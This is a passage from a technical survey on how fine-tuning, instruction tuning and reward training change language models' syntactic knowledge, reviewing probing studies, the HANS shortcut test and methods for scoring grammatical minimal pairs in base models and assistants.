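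Information can also move between words. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. Some probes used only the hidden state of the marker at the start of the sentence, and others used the average of all the hidden states. The researchers fine-tuned three models on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and on film reviews. The table gives the change in probe accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

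| | CoLA: marker | CoLA: average | Reviews: marker | Reviews: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

When the probe reads only the marker, fine-tuning on CoLA seems to have taught the models about word order. Most of that gain disappears when the probe can read every word, and the marker after fine-tuning seldom did better than the average did before it. In RoBERTa, the marker's attention spread over more words in the last three layers. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning collected in the marker information that was already in the sentence.

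The losses after fine-tuning on film reviews are harder to explain away, because they shrink but don't disappear when the probe reads all the words. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information is gone or a linear probe can no longer read it. When they reattached the original word-prediction step to the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, both models predicted words worse than before, especially after film reviews, mainly because of changes in the last layers. This confirms that fine-tuning changed the models substantially, but it doesn't show that they lost grammatical knowledge, because the old prediction step may no longer fit the new hidden states.

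### Does the kind of task matter?

In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model keeps the syntax that its new task needs and loses the rest. They saved 30 checkpoints of BERT during fine-tuning on each of six tasks, with five runs per task. At each checkpoint, they trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on layer 7, where the pretrained model's syntax trees were easiest to recover.

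Training on two kinds of parsing quickly improved the trees, even when the model learned to parse by labelling each word rather than explicitly building a tree. Training on part-of-speech tagging made the trees steadily worse, which is surprising for a grammatical task. But a model can tag words well without information about the sentence's structure, because most English words have a strongly preferred part of speech, and the part of speech of the rest is usually clear from neighbouring words.

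Pérez-Mayos and colleagues say that syntax was "preserved" after fine-tuning on three tasks closer to meaning. Paraphrase detection caused a small, steady loss of correct links between words, and question answering a slightly larger one. With semantic role labelling, which asks who did what to whom, the model lost about 12 points near the start of fine-tuning and more later. They still call this preservation because the ranking of distances between words stayed stable. But a 12-point loss is considerable if we care whether a verb links to the right subject. They also probed only layer 7, so some of the missing structure could have been available elsewhere in the model.

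Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, fine-tuned BERT on ten versions of a task in which it had to decide from one English sentence whether the writer's first language was Italian or another language, such as Korean or Spanish. Before and after fine-tuning, probes estimated 68 sentence properties, including the depth of the syntax tree and the proportion of each kind of word. The score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

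Scores fell mainly in the upper layers, and they fell most when the other language was related to Italian. The last layer's score for tree depth fell by 0.014 after the Korean task and by 0.056 after the Spanish one. Its score for the share of present-tense verbs in the third person singular, such as "opens", fell by 0.17 after the Spanish task, though estimating how often this form occurs is different from choosing it correctly. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that related languages are harder to tell apart (BERT was right 70% of the time for Spanish and 86% for Korean), so fine-tuning replaces more general information with information specific to the task. Their probes used only the marker at the start, so some of the information that seems lost may remain in the representations of the other words.

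### The amount of fine-tuning

Tasks are also hard to compare because their datasets differ enormously in size. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on five tasks, first with all the examples and then with smaller samples. One of their probes, the one for swapped neighbouring words, scored 83.2% on the last layer of the pretrained model. The table shows how fine-tuning changed this score, in percentage points.

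| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change, full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |

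Fine-tuning on recognising duplicate questions and on judging film reviews did about the same damage when each task had 7,000 examples. With the full datasets, recognising duplicate questions appeared far more destructive, leaving the probe at 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

Training on a larger dataset gives a model more varied examples, but it also updates the parameters more times. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the small samples for as many updates as one pass through the full dataset takes. For the duplicate-question task, this meant repeating the same 7,000 examples about 52 times. The probe then scored within 0.1 points of its result for the full dataset, so the damage came from the number of updates rather than the variety of the examples.

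A later task could also undo the effects of an earlier one if it had enough data. When BERT was fine-tuned on film reviews and then on CoLA, the probe's results resembled those for CoLA alone. When BERT was fine-tuned on the duplicate questions and then on the paraphrase task, which had about a hundredth as much data, the probe's performance did not recover.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare tasks only when the datasets are of similar size. This undermines part of Pérez-Mayos and colleagues' comparison, because their question-answering dataset has many times more examples than their paraphrase-detection dataset, so fine-tuning on it updated the parameters many more times. The problem affects Miaschi and colleagues' comparison of ten tasks less, because each task used 2,400 essays.

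Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, however. With 7,000 examples each, CoLA and MNLI still differed by 15 points, and CoLA improved the probe's accuracy at every size. Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on MNLI changed BERT less than fine-tuning on SQuAD, although MNLI is about four times as large. MNLI lowered scores on their syntactic probes by at most about two points. Those probes were small neural networks applied to the relevant words, so they could probably recover information that a simpler probe for swapped words missed.

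### Word overlap instead of structure

A fine-tuned model can keep its syntax and still ignore it. In an influential test of this, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined models trained on MNLI. These models have to decide whether a first sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models often just checked whether the words matched:

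- "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor".
- "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap accepts both. To choose correctly, a model has to work out who paid whom.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates and targets three shortcuts. A model might accept any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words, that is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or that is a complete clause within it. For each shortcut, half the pairs are valid inferences and half are not. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. The HANS figures below are averages over the templates.

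| Shortcut | Premise and invalid hypothesis | BERT, valid pairs | BERT, invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 100% | 16% |

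Guessing would be right 50% of the time. BERT was wrong every time on pairs that only swap subject and object. Three older kinds of network, none pretrained like BERT, did even worse overall on the invalid pairs.

People can find the sentences hard, but they don't make this mistake systematically. Paid volunteers were right 75% of the time on valid pairs and 77% on invalid ones, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

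The training data favored the shortcut. MNLI contains 2,158 examples where word overlap gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have destroyed BERT's knowledge of subjects and objects, because Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at agreement. Merchant and colleagues' later results support this view, since dependency labels, which include "subject" and "object", were almost as easy to recover after fine-tuning on MNLI as before. But Mehrafarin and colleagues found that information about word order became much harder to read from BERT's last layer after fine-tuning on MNLI, so some of the information needed for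 the final decision may have been less accessible there.

With 30,000 examples like those in HANS added to its training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI (84.4%, against 84.1% before). Its original failure therefore did not reflect a limit on what it could learn.

BERT may not have learned to use syntax in general. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates left out, BERT rejected every pair with subject and object swapped, although it had seen none in training. But it also rejected most valid inferences of another kind left out of training, such as the inference from "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" to "The judges saw the athlete". Its accuracy on these fell from 98% to 20%. For some constructions, the extra examples seem to have replaced BERT's habit of accepting pairs whose words match with an equally crude habit of rejecting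 them.

### Choosing between two features

When nearly all the fine-tuning examples fit both a shortcut and the intended rule, a model's pretraining can determine which one it learns. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the amount of pretraining affects the outcome. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the".

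| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase | no | no |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children | no | yes |

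The two features always give the same answer in training and always conflict in the test, so the model's test answers show which one it learned. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. If half the correct answers and half the model's answers are "yes", a model that follows the linguistic feature 90% of the time scores 0.8.

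Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They first used single-feature tasks to check that the models could learn each feature. Even models with little pretraining learned most of the features, although recognising adjectives and one syntactic construction took about 100 million words of pretraining.

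Models needed far more text to prefer those features. On the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa regularly preferred the linguistic one, and it still often chose the surface feature. In tasks like the example above, it usually learned the rule about the main verb, although relying on "the" would also have given a perfect score in training.

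The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones where the features conflicted. The table shows roughly how many of these each group of models needed before they began to favour the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Conflicting examples needed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
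| About 30 billion | few or none |

This helps explain why a successful probe is a poor guide to what a fine-tuned model will do. A model can represent a syntactic feature long before it tends to base a new classification on it. The preference for syntactic features also depended on which surface feature was the alternative. Most models made little use of sentence length, but they strongly favoured whether a sentence was capitalised like a title.

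The amount of text may not be the only cause. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller models for the smaller amounts of text, and the published RoBERTa had also been trained on other kinds of text, including news. The preference appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and they tested no amounts in that range. They also note that models like RoBERTa still relied on shortcuts in inference tasks, where the right answer depends on meaning and knowledge of the world as well as syntax.

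### Larger generative models

Developers now often fine-tune large models by a cheaper method. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and adds a small correction to selected matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is an original matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain only 65,536.

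A low-rank correction can still badly damage a model's knowledge of syntax. Researchers removed grammatical number from BERT's hidden states by erasing one direction, and a rank-1 correction is enough to erase one direction from a matrix's output. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to transform the syntax of sentences. The model became nearly perfect at single transformations. When it had to combine two and was given the intermediate steps, it produced exactly the right sentence 74% to 83% of the time. The hidden states for different transformations became easier to separate during fine-tuning, and the differences appeared mainly in the final layers. This fits the BERT-era finding that task-specific changes are concentrated near the top, but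 the study tracked how the model learned a new skill and didn't test what happened to the syntax it had learned in pretraining.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) is a closer parallel to the older experiments. It describes a way to feed syntax trees into an existing model, and uses the structural probe to compare the original Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions that received only LoRA and versions that also received trees. Adding the trees made syntax easier to recover, mainly in the lower and upper layers, and scores on BLiMP and CoLA also improved. Explicitly syntactic training therefore strengthens what a probe can recover in these much larger models too, as Merchant, Pérez-Mayos and their colleagues reported for BERT.

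These results don't show how much syntactic knowledge a large generative model loses when it is fine-tuned on a task unrelated to grammar, or whether the loss grows with the number of updates as it did in BERT. BERT's scores on HANS also don't predict how a current model would do, because current models have far more pretraining, and Warstadt and colleagues' results suggest that more pretraining makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts.

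Generative models still predict words after fine-tuning, so researchers can give them the same agreement test before and after, without relying on probes. This would be particularly useful for studying continued training on a new language, which corrects agreement errors only in that language. Losses in the original language could therefore resemble those after training on an unrelated task. Testing both languages at several checkpoints would show whether agreement in the original language gets worse as agreement in the new one improves.

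## What does instruction tuning do to a model's grammatical judgements?

Assistants such as ChatGPT rarely make grammatical mistakes in their answers. Yet when researchers test an assistant and its base model on minimal pairs, the assistant often scores lower. Either instruction tuning damages some of the model's grammar, or the usual test works less well on assistants.

### How much assistants lose

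Jumelet and colleagues tested base models and their chat versions on MultiBLiMP by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. The table gives accuracy before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | All languages | Rarest 60% of languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 90.2% → 89.3% | 81.1% → 80.3% | 99.0% → 98.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 90.2% → 85.8% | 78.3% → 73.1% | 98.6% → 96.0% |
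| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 82.7% → 81.5% | 74.4% → 72.5% | 99.5% → 99.1% |

They also fitted a regression to the average scores of all 42 models, with size, model family and tuning as predictors. Tuning was associated with an average loss of 3.3 points. The loss varied a lot between families, with Gemma 3 losing about five times as much as Llama 3.

Tuning a model on particular languages seems to do little to improve its grammar in them. The instruction tuning of Aya Expanse covered 23 languages, 18 of which are in MultiBLiMP. Its 8-billion-parameter version significantly outperformed the chat version of Llama 3 8B in only eight of those 18. EuroLLM, whose *pretraining* concentrated on 35 languages, outperformed the base Llama 3 8B in 19 of the 32 that MultiBLiMP covers. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

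### Comparing sentences and asking about them

White and Arase used three scoring methods on FreqBLiMP, their version of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words:

- **Log-probability score:** compare the probabilities of the two bare sentences.
- **Template:** put each sentence after "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and compare the probabilities of the two complete texts.
- **Yes or no:** ask about each sentence separately whether it is grammatically acceptable, and compare how strongly the model favours "Yes".

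For the last method, the score of a sentence s is

P_yes(s) = P(Yes | question about s) / [P(Yes | question about s) + P(No | question about s)].

The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher score. With scores of 0.95 and 0.90, it passes even though it would answer "yes" to both questions. Comparing scores removes much of the problem with models that call almost everything grammatical. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy used a stricter measure of accuracy, which required the model to favour "Yes" for the grammatical sentence and "No" for the ungrammatical one.

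White and Arase adapted the template and yes-or-no methods from *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024). The table shows White and Arase's results for three base models and the assistants made from them, averaged over the three word-frequency bands.

| Model | Log-probability | Template | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion: base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
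| Gemma 4, 31 billion: assistant | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion: base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion: assistant | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion: base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion: assistant | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Instruction tuning lowered Gemma 4's score by more than 18 points when judgements were measured by log-probability, leaving it not far above chance. But when asked directly, the tuned model had the best score in the study. Qwen2.5's score also fell when measured by log-probability and rose when the model was asked directly, but each change was less than two points.

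White and Arase say that instruction tuning consistently reduces accuracy measured by log-probability, but in their own results Llama 3.1's overall score rose by about a point. Llama lost 0.6 points on common words and gained 2.6 on very rare ones, so the claim holds for all three models only on common words.

With very rare words, Gemma passed 76.0% of pairs before tuning and 58.3% after, but the average margin by which it favoured the grammatical sentence barely changed (2.62 before and 2.58 after, in log-probability). Suppose a base model's margins on four pairs are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the assistant's are 12, 4, −2 and −4. Both average 2.5, but the base model passes all four pairs and the assistant passes two. Gemma's margins must have changed in a similar way, rising on some pairs and falling below zero on others. If tuning had weakened its preference for grammatical sentences in general,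 the average margin would have moved closer to zero.

### Has the grammar changed, or the measurement?

White and Arase suggest that an assistant's probability for a bare sentence may partly reflect what suits a conversation. This is plausible because the requests and answers in instruction tuning come with markers that show whose turn it is. A text that opens with "These casseroles disgust Kayla" has no such markers, so tuning can change the sentence's probability without penalizing the model if the new probability is wrong. The assistant could still know the agreement rule and apply it in its answers.

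If this were the whole explanation, assistants should do at least as well as their base models when asked directly. The three large models in FreqBLiMP do, but other results are mixed. Ide and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the original BLiMP:

| Model | Log-probability, base → assistant | Yes or no, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 79.6% → 77.1% | 73.6% → 88.9% |
| Mixtral, 8×7 billion | 82.5% → 82.3% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
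| Qwen2, 57 billion | 80.4% → 79.7% | 89.0% → 86.8% |

Llama 3 fits the explanation very well. Qwen2 got slightly worse on both measures. So did Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a smaller model that White and Arase tested, which fell from 77.9% to 73.9% by log-probability and from 81.7% to 78.7% when asked.

Another prediction is that the loss should shrink when the sentence appears in a more suitable context. The template reduced Gemma 4's loss, but only from 18.5 points to 13.8. Jumelet and colleagues tried several chat formats with the Gemma 3 assistants and saw no improvement. They also cite earlier evidence that instruction tuning can make models less fluent in languages other than English, so some of the loss on MultiBLiMP may be real.

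A higher yes-or-no score after tuning doesn't prove that a model's grammar has improved, because tuning teaches the model to answer questions. In all three FreqBLiMP models, tuning widened the gap between the "Yes" scores for the two sentences in a pair. For Gemma 4, the average gap on common words grew from 0.08 to 0.41, while accuracy rose by only seven points. Much of the change was therefore in how decisively the model answered. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, also found a difference between base and tuned models. It concludes that tuning is necessary for expert analysis, but that models acquire the relevant skills piecemeal.

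On balance, a change in the measurement best explains the Gemma 4 results, since the two methods disagree by almost 30 points after tuning. This explanation is less convincing for the small Qwen model, which declined on both methods. These studies did not count the grammatical errors that base models and assistants make in their own writing, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

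### What changes inside the model

If tuning left the grammar intact, the parts of the model that carry out agreement should still work in much the same way. Gidi and colleagues repeated their cross-language comparison of attention-head maps on 16 languages and five pairs of base and tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Tuning changed how similar the maps were between languages only slightly and in no consistent direction.

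Gidi and colleagues conclude that tuning does not substantially reorganise the circuits. Their measure can't fully support that, because it compares languages within one model, not the heads of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. If tuning moved the computation to different heads in the same way across languages, the similarity between languages would stay the same. The maps also cover only correctly answered items, so they could not reveal a loss of accuracy.

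Lu and colleagues directly compared models with and without instruction tuning, testing whether they could identify who is to leave in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John told Mary to leave". The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for the models' output and for the best linear probe on their hidden states.

| Model | Output | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 59.4% → 51.0% | 93.8% → 83.3% |
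| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.8% → 77.1% | 98.6% → 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57.3% → 51.0% | 81.2% → 62.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 70.8% → 70.8% | 95.8% → 75.0% |
| Gemma 4, E4B | 56.2% → 46.9% | 60.4% → 66.7% |

In both Llama models, the probe lost about 20 points while the output lost much less or nothing, which suggests that tuning made the information itself harder to recover. For the smallest Qwen model, Lu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that tuning hurt the use of the information more than its encoding, because the output had a relative loss of 14.1% and the probe 11.2%. In percentage points, however, the probe lost more (10.5, compared with 8.4 for the output). Measured by accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, the output again lost more, with nearly all of it gone compared with about a quarter for the probe. Because the conclusion depends so much on how the loss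 is measured, it needs more data than the 48 items tested.

Lower probe scores may also mean only that tuning made particular verbs harder for the probes to identify. In sentences with "promised", the probes for models this small relied largely on verb identity.

Lu and colleagues propose that tuning leaves syntactic information in place but delays the point at which the model can use it. They copied hidden states from one sentence into another and looked for the layer where this best corrected the model's answers. In two base models, that layer was at or near the one where the probe worked best, while in two assistants it was ten layers later. They tested only one of these models, the smallest Qwen, in both base and tuned versions, and its best layer for copying moved from about 18–20 to 26. These results concern understood subjects, and nobody has shown the same delay for agreement.

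### Can rewards teach grammar?

Instruction tuning usually includes training with rewards. The model generates text, another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) used the same technique on very small models to study how children might learn from their parents' reactions. Parents rarely correct a child's grammar, but they say "what?" when they don't understand.

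The experiment had three steps:

1. Liu and colleagues pretrained two-layer models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words that caregivers had said to children.
2. They trained a reward model for each kind of feedback. It learned from recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would react to a child's utterance.
3. The language models generated utterances, and training reinforced those that the reward model scored highly.

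One kind of feedback was structural alignment, where the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern. To measure it, the researchers replaced each word with its part of speech and compared the pairs of neighbouring parts of speech in the two sentences. If a child says "he wants milk" and the parent answers "he likes milk too", both sentences contain pronoun–verb and verb–noun. The parent's answer also contains noun–adverb, so two of the three pairs are shared and the score is 2/3.

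The table shows how each reward changed the probability that a generated utterance was grammatical, according to an automatic classifier. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the same models without rewards.

| Feedback | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Requests for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
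| Warmth and approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except those of acknowledgements. Structural alignment probably helps because adults are more likely to reuse a correct pattern. The harm from staying close to the child's meaning is more surprising. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. The two sentences then mean nearly the same thing, so the reward model learns to favour the kind of utterance that needed correcting.

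The models wrote more grammatically with these rewards, but none of the rewards reliably improved their ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test with vocabulary suited to children. The models may have come to prefer safe patterns. With structural alignment, typical utterances included "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". The analysis controlled for utterance length, but that doesn't rule this out. The models may also have learned something the benchmarks miss, because the mistakes children make in speech overlap only partly with what BLiMP and Zorro test.

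One reward did raise the benchmark scores. To find out how much this kind of training could achieve in principle, Liu and colleagues trained its reward model to tell apart the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP and Zorro. Rewards that carry precise information about grammar can therefore improve a model's preferences between sentences, although this test was hardly independent because the information came from the benchmarks. Ratings of an assistant's answers reflect helpfulness and much else besides grammar, so they are closer to the caregivers' indirect signals. However, a two-layer model is a poor guide to how such ratings affect a large model.

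### Testing an assistant

The choice of scoring method can matter more than instruction tuning. For agreement across a relative clause with an attractor, six of the base models in FreqBLiMP averaged 65.5% by log-probability and 82.3% when asked yes or no, on sentences with common words. On one set of sentences with embedded questions, log-probability gave the higher score, 95.7% against 75.5%. A researcher who scores a base model with one method and its instruction-tuned version with the other could easily mistake the difference between methods for an effect of tuning.

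The best way to find out what a model learned from pretraining is to test the base version by log-probability. For an assistant, the yes-or-no comparison is the better main measure, reported alongside the log-probability score, with both methods also applied to the base model.

| Method | Main use | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of bare sentences | Base models | In an assistant, a low score may reflect unfamiliar input |
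| Template | A check on the bare-sentence score | It may correct only part of the problem |
| Comparing "Yes" scores | Large assistants | A rise may come from better question answering |
| Choosing between sentences A and B | When only the model's written answer is available | The model may favour one letter |

Ide and colleagues recommend combining the template and yes-or-no methods. With Qwen2, the combination beat the human score on BLiMP by 1.6 points. If only one method can be used, they recommend the template, but that advice came before Gemma 4, whose assistant scored 66% with the template and 88% with yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no method can also underestimate small base models. Gemma 4 E4B averaged 53% with it and 77% by log-probability, so the low score shows that the model could not handle the question.

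The wording of the question also affects the scores. Ide and colleagues used five versions of each prompt. Across these versions, the yes-or-no scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points for the Llama 3 base model and 0.3 for the assistant. With a closed model that returns only text, it is safer to ask for a choice between A and B and to present each pair in both orders.

All these methods measure a model's judgements about sentences it didn't write. To learn how often an assistant makes agreement errors in its own answers, a tester has to collect answers and count the errors. Errors are rare in ordinary text, so the prompts should call for sentences with long subjects and attractors. For comparison, the base model should continue similar texts.
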